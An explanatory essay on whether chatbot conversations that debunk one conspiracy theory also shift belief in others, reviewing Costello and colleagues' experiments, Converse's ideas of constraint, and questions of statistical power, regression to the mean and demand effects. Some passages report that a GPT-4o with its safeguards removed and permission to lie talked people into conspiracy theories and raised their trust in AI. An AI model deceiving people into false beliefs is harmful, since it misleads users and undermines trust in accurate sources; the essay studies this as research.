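# How changing one belief with a chatbot affects related beliefs

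## What it means for persuasion to spill over to other beliefs

When people change their minds about one claim, their opinions of other claims may change too, including claims that nobody raised with them. Suppose someone who believes that an organised plot killed John F. Kennedy spends eight minutes typing with a chatbot, which goes through their evidence and argues that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. By the end, they are no longer sure about the plot. Their answers to a questionnaire then show that they have also become less sure that the US military recovered an alien craft at Roswell, New Mexico, in 1947, although neither they nor the chatbot had mentioned Roswell.

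The person is invented, but *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported an average change of this kind among several hundred Americans.

In the example, the Kennedy plot is the target belief, the claim the persuader argues about. Roswell is an untargeted belief, which researchers measure before and after the persuasion but the persuader doesn't discuss. Spillover is a change in an untargeted belief caused by persuasion about the target belief. It can strengthen or weaken the untargeted belief, since a chatbot can talk people into a claim as well as out of it. A study that records only the target belief will miss spillover, and so may misjudge how much one conversation changes a person's views. Most of the difficulty in studying spillover is showing that the persuasion caused the change.

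### Beliefs that go together and beliefs that move together

The vocabulary for this is much older than chatbots. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, an essay on how politicians and ordinary voters organise their opinions differently, Converse (1964) used "constraint" for whatever binds a person's ideas into a system, and distinguished two kinds.

Static constraint is the tendency of certain beliefs to occur together in the same people at one moment. Converse described it as how well you can predict a person's other attitudes if you know one of them. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the US state pension, probably also opposes nationalising industries and steeply progressive income tax. A single survey can measure static constraint.

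Dynamic constraint is the tendency of a change in one belief to cause a change in another. Converse defined it as the probability that a change in how a person sees one idea "would psychologically require" some compensating change in the person's other ideas. A single survey cannot measure this, because one belief has to change before its effect on others can be observed.

Static constraint doesn't imply dynamic constraint. Even if most people who believe in the Kennedy plot also believe in the Roswell craft, weakening one belief won't necessarily weaken the other. Converse's account of where constraint comes from helps explain why. A little of it comes from logic, since nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once. (Even here, Converse noted, Americans who wanted more welfare services tended to be the ones most insistent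 on cutting taxes.) Much more of it comes from society. People pick up opinions in packages, and they can learn that two ideas go together without learning why. Or two opinions may both come from a person's place in society, a link Converse likened to a spurious correlation, where two things go together only because both depend on a third. A man who picked up both the Kennedy and Roswell beliefs from the same circle of friends has no particular reason to drop one when he drops the other.

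A change in one opinion can also spread to another when the two are uncorrelated, as Coppock and Green (2022) point out in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*. For example, if an argument raises the target opinion by ten points in everybody, and the other opinion rises by ten points in everybody as a result, the correlation between them is still zero.

Converse also described the centrality of beliefs. Suppose a voter likes a policy and the party that supports it, and then the party switches sides. The voter may turn against the party or the policy, and whichever they turn against is by definition the less central of the two. This can make spillover hard to detect, because a real compensating change may occur in a belief that the researchers didn't think to measure. If beliefs about Roswell don't change, that is fairly weak evidence that nothing else did.

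### How an experiment measures spillover

The first study in the paper by Costello and colleagues shows the basic design. Participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). A person's average rating is their general conspiracy belief. Each participant then described, in their own words, a theory they found credible. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo summarized the description in one sentence, which the participant also rated. This self-chosen theory, called the focal conspiracy, was the target belief.

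About 60% of participants were then randomly assigned to a three-round conversation in which the model argued against their focal conspiracy. The rest, the control group, had an equally long conversation with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Afterwards, everyone rated the theories again.

The ratings beforehand show where each person started. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in respects nobody measured, so a systematic difference that appears later should come from the conversation. The control conversation accounts for the effects of chatting with an AI or filling in the same questionnaire twice. Answering questions can itself change people's later answers. Converse recounts an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long list of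 questions for students. Nobody pointed out the connections, yet a week later the students' answers had become more consistent. In the control conversation about pets, the model had instructions to disagree, so this version also accounts for the effect of being contradicted by a machine. Costello and colleagues found no significant differences between the three control topics and pooled them.

If a person's focal conspiracy is also one of the 15 theories, as the Kennedy plot is, keeping it in the average counts part of the effect on the target belief as spillover. To avoid this, Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 to find the theories that matched each person's focal conspiracy, about 0.7 per person, and dropped them from the average.

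The size of the spillover makes most sense relative to the size of the direct effect. The spillover ratio expresses this:

spillover ratio = effect on the untargeted belief ÷ effect on the target belief

Each effect is the change in the treatment group minus the change in the control group. If belief in the target theory falls from 80 to 62 in the treatment group and from 80 to 78 in the control group, the effect is −18 − (−2) = −16 points. If belief in an untargeted theory falls from 60 to 54 in the treatment group and from 60 to 56 in the control group, the effect is −6 − (−4) = −2 points. The ratio of the second effect to the first is −2 ÷ −16 = 0.125, or one eighth. Without subtracting the control group's changes, the ratio would be −6 ÷ −18, or one third.

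The ratio is based on average effects, so it doesn't show how many people changed their beliefs. An average effect of two points could mean that everyone moved by two points, or that one person in ten moved by twenty and the rest didn't move. The ratio also becomes unstable when the effect on the target belief is small, because it then involves dividing by a number close to zero.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread. A d of 0.5 therefore means a difference of half a standard deviation. A ratio of two d's can differ from a ratio of the same two effects in points, because the two sets of ratings may not be equally spread out. For example, Costello and colleagues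 left out anyone who at first rated their focal conspiracy below 50, so the starting ratings for that belief covered only the upper half of the scale. A narrower spread gives a larger d for the same change in points.

Coppock and Green calculated a ratio of this sort for newspaper opinion pieces, pooling three samples of readers. The article gave the ratio as 1.4%, later corrected in the *Errata* to −1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. A negative ratio means that the untargeted opinions moved in the opposite direction from the targeted one. But the interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no spillover. They would be hard to reconcile with the ratio of one-eighth (12.5%) in the invented example.

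### Four ways an untargeted belief can move

If an experiment finds a ratio clearly above zero, at least four causes could have moved the untargeted belief, and more than one may be at work.

Persuasion can spill over when people draw inferences from the changed belief. For example, someone who concludes that the government did not cover up the truth about Kennedy may take this as a reason to think it less prone to cover-ups, and so lower their belief in Roswell. If spillover works this way, beliefs that the person connects with Kennedy should change, and they should change more when the connection is tight and the target belief changed a lot. Unconnected beliefs should not change, and belief in rival explanations of the same event might even rise. All of this assumes that people draw the inference. The essay *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* suggests that they often don't, because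 searching memory for affected beliefs takes effort, and that a cue connecting two issues should make the search easier. If so, reminding people of the connection should increase spillover. In the essay's test with 2,414 respondents, the target beliefs changed but the linked beliefs did not detectably change, with or without the cue.

A shift in general outlook would look different. Here the conversation weakens something broad, such as the suspicion that powerful people are usually plotting, and every belief that rests on it sinks a little. The movement should be wide and shallow, and it should reach theories with no connection to Kennedy except that they too are conspiracy theories. True conspiracies make a useful test. If the person has simply become less suspicious, belief in those should fall as well, whereas someone who has learned to ask for better evidence should go on believing them.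 Costello and colleagues included three true ones, among them MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The gap between belief in the true and the false theories widened by about 1.5 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 2.95. That leans towards better judgement without establishing it. (The numbers from this experiment are those first published. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues deposited corrected data with somewhat smaller samples, and they still report reduced belief in unrelated conspiracies.)

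A third possibility is that the conversation changes how much the person trusts a source. They may come away thinking that chatbots know what they are talking about, remember that chatbots generally dismiss alien stories, and defer to them on Roswell. In that case, ratings of trust should change along with the beliefs, and the spillover should reach every subject on which the person knows the source's position, conspiracy or not, and no others. Trust does seem to change. In a small extra sample of 101 people, all of whom had the debunking conversation, Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI rose afterwards (d = 0.45), though there was no control group. Greater trust need not reflect greater accuracy. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people reported more trust in AI after a chatbot argued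 for a conspiracy theory than after it argued against one.

The last possible explanation is a measurement artefact, in which the rating changes but the belief does not. The best-known example is regression to the mean. Ratings reflect both conviction and chance, so a set of highly rated theories will include some that were rated highly by chance, and the next ratings will tend to be lower whatever happens in between. When Costello and colleagues looked only at untargeted theories that participants had initially rated above 50, ratings fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and by 3.3 points in the control group, who had talked about pets, firefighters and doctors. Regression should affect both groups equally, so subtracting the control group's change removes it.

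Subtracting the control group's change in ratings does not remove the effect of participants guessing what the researcher wants. People who have just spent eight minutes hearing that their conspiracy theory is wrong can easily guess that the researcher wants lower ratings, while people who chatted about firefighters cannot. If this guessing lowers ratings, they should fall for every item that looks like part of the study, whether or not it is related to the target. The effect should also shrink when people answer weeks later in a survey that seems unrelated to the first.

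Comparing a linked belief with an unlinked one can help show whether persuasion has spilled over. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) made this comparison in language-model agents, so its results are no guide to how people respond. After persuasion strengthened one important belief in an agent, a related belief also rose, while a belief the agent had picked as unimportant stayed comparatively low and stable. This makes a general upward drift in the numbers an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence against eagerness to please, because an agent or person trying to please may well work out which other belief ought to change.

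Genuine spillover counts as dynamic constraint only if the change in the target belief causes the change in the other beliefs. A conversation that taught a general lesson may have changed both beliefs without either changing the other. Coppock and Green therefore require persuasive material that bears directly on the target issue and not on the others. Even with such material, they count a change in the target attitude alone as evidence against dynamic constraint, but conclude little if several attitudes change. It seems doubtful that chatbot conversations meet this requirement, because they can include advice to think critically, which applies as much to conspiracy theories about Roswell as to those about Kennedy. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo code the transcripts of their debunking conversations, and it classified 99% of them as at least moderately encouraging critical thinking,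 though they did not check this coding against human raters.

### Ways to represent what a person believes

Predicting spillover requires a model of a person's beliefs. The simplest model uses a single number. If that number measures belief in the target claim, the model cannot predict changes in any other belief. If it measures a general leaning towards conspiracy theories, lowering it lowers belief in every theory at once, much as a shift in outlook would. A model with a separate number for each claim can represent someone who believes in Roswell and rejects the Kennedy plot, but without links between the numbers, persuasion about one claim leaves the others unchanged. A belief network adds those links. Each belief is a point, and each link specifies how strongly, and in which direction, one belief moves with another, so a change can affect one neighbouring belief and not the next. This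 flexibility requires many more numbers. Fifteen conspiracy theories make 105 pairs, and 210 possible links if Kennedy can affect Roswell more than Roswell affects Kennedy.

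## Chatbot debates about one conspiracy theory and belief in the others

The best evidence that a chatbot debate about one conspiracy theory lowers belief in others comes from the first study in the 2024 paper by Costello and colleagues. They analysed data from 774 Americans, all of whom already found some conspiracy theory credible, so the results may not apply to people who believe in none. The most common topics were aliens, the Kennedy assassination and COVID-19.

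GPT-4 Turbo received each treatment group member's own account of the theory and their rating of it, with instructions to "very effectively persuade" them to stop believing it. The instructions contained nothing about other theories. Belief in the focal conspiracy started at about 84. After three rounds of conversation, it had fallen by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7, d = 1.15). At that point, 27.4% of the treatment group rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

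### How far the other beliefs moved

Belief in the other theories also fell, but by much less. The table covers all the listed theories that did not match a person's focal conspiracy, then only those the person had rated above 50 beforehand. The first ratio is the effect divided by 16.8, and the last column is one d value divided by the other.

| Untargeted beliefs | Change in treatment group | Change in control group | Effect | Spillover ratio in points | Spillover ratio in d |
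|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-matching theories | −3.05 | +1.64 | −4.69 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Only those rated above 50 beforehand | −9.39 | −3.32 | −6.07 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The ratio for theories that people already believed is probably the fairer comparison, because those theories had about as much room to fall as the focal conspiracy. The focal conspiracy had to start at 50 or above, and the other theories in this ratio also started above 50. Participants rated the average listed theory at only 38.6 before the conversation, and someone who rates the faked moon landing at 3 can barely lower it.

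The two ratios also depend on how the direct effect is measured. Participants rated their focal conspiracy in a sentence that GPT-4 Turbo had written from their own account, but they rated the other theories in standard wording. For 303 people, the focal conspiracy closely matched a theory on the list, so Costello and colleagues could measure the direct effect with the standard wording too. It was 12.04 points (95% confidence interval 7.46 to 16.63). Dividing by 12.04 instead of 16.8 raises the two ratios to 0.39 and 0.50. This suggests giving a range of roughly a quarter to a half instead of a single figure. The range keeps the lower ratios because these 303 people may differ from the rest and the interval is wide.

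The control group's changes account for much of both estimates. Among theories that people already believed, regression to the mean probably explains about a third of the treatment group's 9.39-point fall. Without a control group, a researcher would have counted the whole fall as spillover and calculated a ratio of 0.56.

Across all the theories, by contrast, the control group's average rose by 1.64 points. The reason is unclear, though people may find a statement slightly more believable the second time they read it. The rise is probably not a misprinted fall, because a d of 0.21 and a standard deviation of about 20 points imply a gap of 4.2 points between the groups. That is close to the 4.69 points expected if the control group rose by 1.64, and far from the 1.41 expected if it fell by that amount.

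If the control group's average rose while its ratings of believed theories fell, its ratings of the theories it doubted must have risen. Suppose a typical participant believed a third of the theories. Ratings of the other two thirds would then have risen by about 4 points in the control group and barely changed in the treatment group. So the conversation apparently lowered belief in doubted theories by about 4 points relative to the control group, compared with about 6 points for believed theories. This arithmetic is rough, and the one third is a guess, but it suggests a broad effect, which a shift in general outlook would produce, rather than one limited to one or two neighbouring beliefs.

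The spillover was still present two months later, when 529 of the participants answered the questions again. Belief in the theories that people had originally believed was 5.34 points lower in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 8.40). Costello and colleagues also report that the treatment group's average belief across all the theories was 2.46 points below its starting level. This is weaker evidence because it compares the treatment group with its own earlier answers rather than with the control group.

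Belief in the focal conspiracy didn't rebound either. It changed by 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, with a confidence interval of about two points either way. This is a little surprising if belief in the other theories had been helping to sustain belief in the focal one. Belief in the others had fallen much less, so one might have expected it to raise belief in the focal one again.

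The exact numbers are in some doubt. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, *Science* issued an expression of concern after Costello and colleagues found inconsistencies in their dataset. Phelan, in a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal, reports that the screening criteria in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis and that a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public data.

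The corrected data from Costello and colleagues cover 748 participants in this study, compared with 774 in the original figures used here. If the correction had only removed 26 people from the treatment group, those 26 would have had to differ from everyone else by about 18 points on average to change the 4.69 by one point. But a correction can do more than remove people, so it would be unwise to rely on the second decimal place of any ratio.

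### Why small studies miss spillover

A rule of thumb for experiments with two groups is that each group needs about 16/d² people. This gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level. (The 16 is a rounded version of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%.)

Detecting the effect on the focal conspiracy takes about 12 people per group (16 ÷ 1.15²), while detecting the effect on general conspiracy belief takes about 360 (16 ÷ 0.21²). A study with 50 people in each group would be almost certain to detect the direct effect but would have less than one chance in five of detecting the spillover. If its researchers then reported that the persuasion had changed only the target belief, the small sample could explain why they found no spillover.

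By this rule, the 2024 study was only just large enough. Its 774 participants were split 60 to 40, which made it about as informative as a study with two equal groups of 370. Everyone had also rated the same theories beforehand, and adjusting for those ratings reduces the required sample. If the ratings before and after have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9, for example, the required number of people per group would fall from 360 to about 70.

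Because the rule squares d, halving the spillover quadruples the required sample, from about 360 to about 1,450 per group. Finding out which beliefs the spillover reaches is even harder, because researchers have to detect a difference between two small effects. The 2024 results are averages over many theories, so they can't show whether people who had talked about aliens lowered their belief in Roswell more than their belief that the US government knew in advance about Pearl Harbor. The answer would differ depending on whether the beliefs form a network or reflect a single general leaning.

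### When the chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory

If talking people out of one conspiracy theory makes them doubt others, talking them into one might make them believe others more. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in both directions in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, another version of their paper on truth-constrained AI. They asked participants for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and kept those who rated it between 25 and 75. A random half talked to a model that argued for the theory, and the other half talked to one that argued against it.

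The first study, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and explicit permission to lie. Belief in the conspiracy theory under discussion rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for it (95% confidence interval 12.3 to 15.1) and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it (10.2 to 14.2). Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in a second study with 814 people, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

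Participants also completed the 15-statement Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale before and after the conversation. In exploratory analyses, Costello and colleagues found that scores rose slightly after the model argued for the conspiracy theory under discussion and fell slightly after it argued against it.

This looks like spillover in both directions, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that the scale's statements mostly concern secret plots in general, such as the claim that the government murders citizens or well-known people and hides it. In the first study, 178 people had chosen the Kennedy assassination as their focal conspiracy. Someone newly convinced that the CIA killed Kennedy has already accepted an instance of that general claim, so agreeing with it more strongly is close to repeating the target belief. The 2024 list is a cleaner test because its items are separate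 events.

The other reason is that the experiment had no neutral group. Participants were randomly assigned to pro-conspiracy or debunking conversations, so the gap between the two halves must come from the conversations, but it is harder to say how much each type contributed. In 2024, general conspiracy belief rose by 1.64 points in a control group that had discussed nothing relevant. If something similar happened in 2026, part of the small rise after the pro-conspiracy conversations would have happened anyway, and the fall after the debunking ones would understate their effect. Without a neutral group, there is also no proper spillover ratio for either direction.

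In a third study, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. With this instruction, it raised belief in the focal conspiracy less than before, by 4.83 points. Scores on the general scale also moved somewhat less, though in the same directions. The change in the focal belief may have caused the change in the others, or a less persuasive conversation may have had a smaller direct effect on all of them.

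Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the model had misled them, and a second chatbot conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief in the focal conspiracy by 17.7 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. But after the correction, participants rated only the focal conspiracy and did not complete the general scale a third time, so it is unknown whether the correction also reversed the spillover to other conspiracy beliefs.

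The untargeted beliefs may also affect the targeted one. In all three studies, people who started with higher general conspiracy belief responded less to arguments against the focal conspiracy, relative to arguments for it. In the 2024 data, a difference of this kind was not statistically significant (p = .108). Even the 10% of participants with the highest general conspiracy belief lowered their belief in the focal conspiracy by 9.07 points more than the control group.

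### Trust in the chatbot

In the first of the 2026 studies, trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued for a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 points after it argued against one. General conspiracy belief moved in opposite directions in the two groups. This rules out the simplest explanation based on trust, in which people defer to the usual chatbot view that conspiracy theories are false, because general conspiracy belief would then have fallen in both groups.

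Trust could still affect belief in other theories in a different way, because people can guess a chatbot's position on them from the conversation they have just had. Someone who has heard a chatbot argue for a Kennedy assassination plot could reasonably expect it to support the Roswell UFO theory too. Greater trust in that chatbot would then raise belief in the Roswell theory, while greater trust in a debunking chatbot would lower it. To test this, researchers would need to ask participants what they expect the chatbot to say about theories it never discussed.

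Trust in AI makes some difference to the effect on the target belief. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants. For each extra point of trust in AI that people reported beforehand, on a seven-point scale, the debunking effect was 2.13 points larger. People with low trust, one standard deviation below the average, still lowered their belief by 10.7 points, so most of the direct effect doesn't seem to depend on deference. The same may not be true of the spillover, since people had heard no evidence about the other theories and may have had little to judge them by except the chatbot's apparent attitude.

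### Whether the other theories were really untargeted

Some of the theories on the 2024 list are closely related. Besides the Roswell craft, the list includes the claim that Area 51, a base in Nevada, contains hidden alien craft or bodies. One participant's account of their focal conspiracy mentioned Area 51, Roswell and two other supposed sightings. Costello and colleagues removed a theory from the average only if the participant's statement affirmed it, and a person who wrote only about Roswell may not have affirmed anything about Area 51. Area 51 would then have stayed in the average, even though the chatbot had spent three rounds arguing that the government is not hiding aliens.

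Near-duplicates of the debated theory probably account for only a small part of the 4.69-point drop. About 14 theories remained for each person after the matches were removed. If every participant had one near-duplicate left among them, and belief in it fell by the full 12 points that Costello and colleagues found for matching theories, the average would fall by about 0.8 points, less than a fifth of the drop. Five or six of the 14 would have to be near-duplicates to produce the whole effect, which seems unlikely for a list that ranges from Princess Diana to the recipe for Coca-Cola.

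The larger estimate, a fall of 6.07 points for theories that people already believed, is more sensitive to near-duplicates of the debated theory. If someone believed only four of the remaining theories and one was a near-duplicate, that theory alone would lower their average by 3 points, about half of the estimate. The ratio of 0.36 is therefore a fairer comparison in one respect, but a near-duplicate can distort it more easily.

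The debunking conversations included general advice to think critically. This is a more serious complication than duplication, because the advice may have given people a direct reason to doubt most of the list. The chatbot was not told to give such advice, though it was told to hold a conversation that would let people "reflect on, and change, their beliefs".

*Just the Facts* reports that about 12 days after the 2024 conversations, 623 participants answered six questions about actively open-minded thinking, meaning willingness to take evidence against one's own beliefs seriously. The treatment and control groups hardly differed (d = 0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.20). Costello and colleagues calculated this result for another purpose, but if the conversations had made people more critical thinkers in general, the treatment group should have scored higher.

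This is evidence against a broad change in thinking style, but it is weaker than it might seem because the interval extends almost to 0.21, the size of the spillover. The questions also measure how people see themselves, and a person can learn one useful argument about secret plots without feeling any more open-minded.

A better test would separate the facts about the target from the general advice. *Just the Facts* suggests this is practical, because in its second study a single tailored message from the AI had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Researchers could remove any general advice from such a message before the participant saw it, and check whether belief in the other theories still fell. If it did, that would be good evidence that the change in the target belief caused the spillover; otherwise, the advice was probably responsible.

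### Whether participants were trying to please

The 2026 findings don't rule out the possibility that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants trying to please the researchers would have raised their general ratings after a pro-conspiracy conversation and lowered them after a debunking one, which is the observed pattern. Asking about theories in one block can also make people answer them all similarly, as Costello and colleagues note. A participant who had just lowered one rating might therefore have lowered the others slightly too.

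Costello and colleagues, in their paper with Pelrine, cite *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), in which the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested for this problem. Mummolo and Peterson repeated several survey experiments and told some randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find, and the results stayed the same. This is reassuring about surveys in general, but an eight-minute argument with a chatbot puts more pressure on people than a paragraph of text does.

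*Just the Facts* provides more direct evidence on whether participants lowered their ratings to please the researchers. In its first study, Costello and colleagues told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief in the focal conspiracy fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 points in the group that had the standard conversation, a difference that chance could easily explain. In another group, the AI still called the theory false and tried to persuade participants, but was instructed not to use evidence or reasoned argument. These participants could tell what answer the researchers wanted, yet their belief fell by only 3.8 points, so a wish to please can't explain most of the direct effect.

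The same reassurance doesn't apply to the spillover, because the spillover is much smaller than the direct effect. A control group in the second study lowered its ratings by 1.4 points without hearing any argument about its theories. Subtracting that from the 3.8 points leaves about 2.4 points that could come from a wish to please, or from rapport, storytelling and flat contradiction. That is a small part of the 11-point direct effect but about half of the 4.69-point spillover. The comparison with the forewarned group would not have revealed a bias of that size, since it could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

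The two-month survey is better evidence on whether participants lowered their ratings of other conspiracy theories to please the researchers. Anyone who had done so would have had to remember to do it again two months later, with no conversation to prompt them, yet most of the effect on previously believed theories remained. Participants could have guessed the survey's purpose, since the same researchers were repeating the same questions, and the confidence interval allows for considerable fading. Still, a wish to please seems unlikely to explain all of the spillover.

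### Later experiments

Researchers have replicated the direct effect several times. In the second study of the 2024 paper, belief in the focal conspiracy fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group. Costello and colleagues dropped the list of 15 theories from that study because rating them first might have prompted people to name one as their own. They instead measured participants' intentions, and found them more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the focal conspiracy. These intentions are not spillover, because they concerned the same conspiracy the chatbot had debated.

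The second study in *Just the Facts* used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 903 participants. The standard conversation lowered belief in the focal conspiracy by about 13 points relative to the control group, but Costello and colleagues again asked only about that conspiracy. Of these experiments, only those in which the chatbot argued both sides measured general conspiracy belief a second time, and three of the original study's authors also worked on them.

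Others have applied the method to current events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that belief in theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk fell by about 7 points. This raises the question of whether a conversation can affect beliefs about later events.

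## Chatbot experiments on later events, groups and policies

In two experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, people who suspected a conspiracy behind a recent shooting debated it with a chatbot. A month or two later, they answered questions about a newer crime. This is an unusually clean test of spillover because the crime hadn't happened yet when they debated the chatbot, so the chatbot couldn't have argued about it.

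### Two shootings and the crimes that followed

In July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. Costello, Rabb and colleagues began their first experiment three days later, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motive. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. Half talked with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, which argued against conspiracy theories about the shooting. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the shooting, and a quarter talked with the model about whether cats or dogs make better companions. The main analysis covers the 472 people whose written accounts of the shooting were conspiratorial or possibly so.

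The debunking conversation lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 6.95 points relative to the conversation about pets (d = 0.38). The second experiment took place about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. It used the same design with a newer Gemini model and 1,042 believers, and the effect was 7.48 points (d = 0.37). In both experiments, belief in "a cover-up or conspiracy" fell by about as much, but that belief nearly restates the target belief. The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, which is more distinct from the target belief, and the conversation did not detectably change it. Support had little room to fall, since the group that discussed pets averaged only 12 out of 100.

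Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. Of the original believers, 270 answered a survey about this second incident. Costello, Rabb and colleagues compared those who had debated the first attempt with the others. The debaters were less likely to think that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth about the second attempt (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.84). They were also less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden from most people (0.48, 0.29 to 0.78). An odds ratio of 0.52 means that the odds are about half as high, so if 50% of the others gave an answer, about 34% of the debaters would.

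These effects are surprisingly large. A common way to put an odds ratio on the same scale as d is to multiply its natural logarithm by √3/π, or about 0.55. This gives about 0.36 and 0.40, so beliefs about the second attempt apparently moved as much as the belief the chatbot had argued against two months earlier. The spillover ratio would then be about 1, compared with 0.18 to 0.46 in the 2024 experiment.

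One likely reason is the small sample. With only 270 people, an estimated effect must be large to reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to be overestimates. The interval for the question about a powerful few runs from a d of about 0.10 to about 0.65, so the true spillover could be much smaller than the estimate. The researchers also had not registered their analysis of this experiment in advance.

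The content of the chatbot's messages may be another reason. Costello, Rabb and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each of the chatbot's sentences, and checked a sample of the results against human coders. The share of sentences making factual arguments was 9.7 percentage points lower in the Trump debates than in debates about older conspiracy theories. The share urging caution while little is known was 7.2 points higher, and the share pointing to credible sources was 6.2 points higher. Advice to wait for the evidence after a shooting applies to the second attempt as directly as to the first, so people may simply have remembered it.

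More was known about Kirk's killer, and the Kirk debates resembled those about older conspiracies more closely. About two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, an attacker shot worshippers and started a fire at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. When 872 of the Kirk believers answered questions about this attack, conspiracy beliefs were only 0.46 points lower among those who had the debunking conversation (95% confidence interval −3.30 to 2.37, p = .75).

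This fits the explanation that the Trump result came from general advice to be cautious, since the Kirk debates contained less of it. But both attempts on Trump also had the same intended victim, whereas Kirk and a congregation in Michigan have little in common, so people who drew inferences from one event to the next would also have changed their minds more in the Trump case. Two pairs of events aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

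The Kirk result doesn't rule out a spillover, either. If the spillover were roughly a quarter to a half of the direct effect, as in 2024, a direct effect of about 7 points would produce a spillover of 2 to 3.5 points, and less if it faded over the month. The confidence interval implies that the follow-up could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. Using later events adds to this imprecision, because nobody can rate a crime before it happens and researchers therefore can't adjust for where each person started.

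The Kirk follow-up also included five general statements, such as the claim that small secret groups control world politics. Average belief in these was 3.33 points lower in the treatment group (−6.57 to −0.09). This difference is barely significant and depends on who returned for the follow-up. About 86% of the treatment group returned, compared with 82% of the others. On the question about a cover-up, treated people who returned had ended the conversation less conspiratorial than those who didn't, while the reverse was true in the control groups, a pattern that would exaggerate the effect.

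To correct for dropout, Costello, Rabb and colleagues estimated each person's probability of returning and weighted the returners by its inverse. A returner with a 50% chance of coming back counts as two people, to stand in for a similar person who didn't. The weighted effect was a fall of 2.34 points and was no longer significant (−5.61 to 0.92, p = .16). It is about a third of the direct effect, a ratio in line with the 2024 range but also compatible with zero. The researchers note that 2.34 and 3.33 are close to the 2.46-point fall two months after the 2024 conversations, but that earlier fall wasn't measured against a control group.

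### The persistence analysis

Because the comparison between groups might be too weak to detect anything, the Kirk follow-up had a second planned analysis. It came from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), who had used it in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. This "persistence analysis" sets aside which conversation people had. It asks whether the people whose belief about Kirk changed most were also the people with lower conspiracy beliefs a month later. The equation is

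later belief = a + b × belief before the conversation + c × belief just after it

where c is the share of the immediate change that is still visible later. For the church attack, c was 0.12 (p = .019), and for the general statements it was 0.19 (p < .001). Suppose two people both rated their Kirk theory at 80, and after the conversation one had dropped to 60 while the other was still at 80. A month later, the one who dropped would on average be 2.4 points lower on the church attack and 3.8 points lower on the general statements.

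The experiment randomised which conversation people had, not whether they changed their mind. People who readily gave up a theory about Kirk might have doubted the next theory anyway, so these figures can't simply be read as spillover ratios of 12% and 19%. Costello, Rabb and colleagues accept that the estimate isn't causal and call the results suggestive. They think serious distortion is unlikely, because whatever caused it would have to affect the ratings just after the conversation and a month later, but not the one a few minutes before.

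Ordinary noise in people's ratings could be enough, however. Imagine that nobody changes their mind at all. Each person has a fixed level of suspicion, and every rating is that level plus some random error. Two people first answer 80, but one has a true level of 70 and the other of 85. Their second ratings will tend to reveal the difference, and so will their ratings of some other conspiracy theory a month later. The analysis will then find that people who "changed" more believed less afterwards. If r is the correlation between two ratings of the same unchanged belief, and k is the number of points by which the later belief rises for each extra point of true suspicion, then

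c = k × r ÷ (1 + r)

With r = 0.8 and k = 0.4, c is 0.18, almost exactly the figure for the general statements. I have no evidence that these values of r and k are right, but they aren't extreme.

The share of the change that carried over did not differ significantly between people who had debated Kirk's death and those who had read a list or chatted about pets. Costello, Rabb and colleagues expected this because they assume that part of any change lasts, whatever caused it. Noise would produce the same result, so this finding doesn't help decide between the two interpretations.

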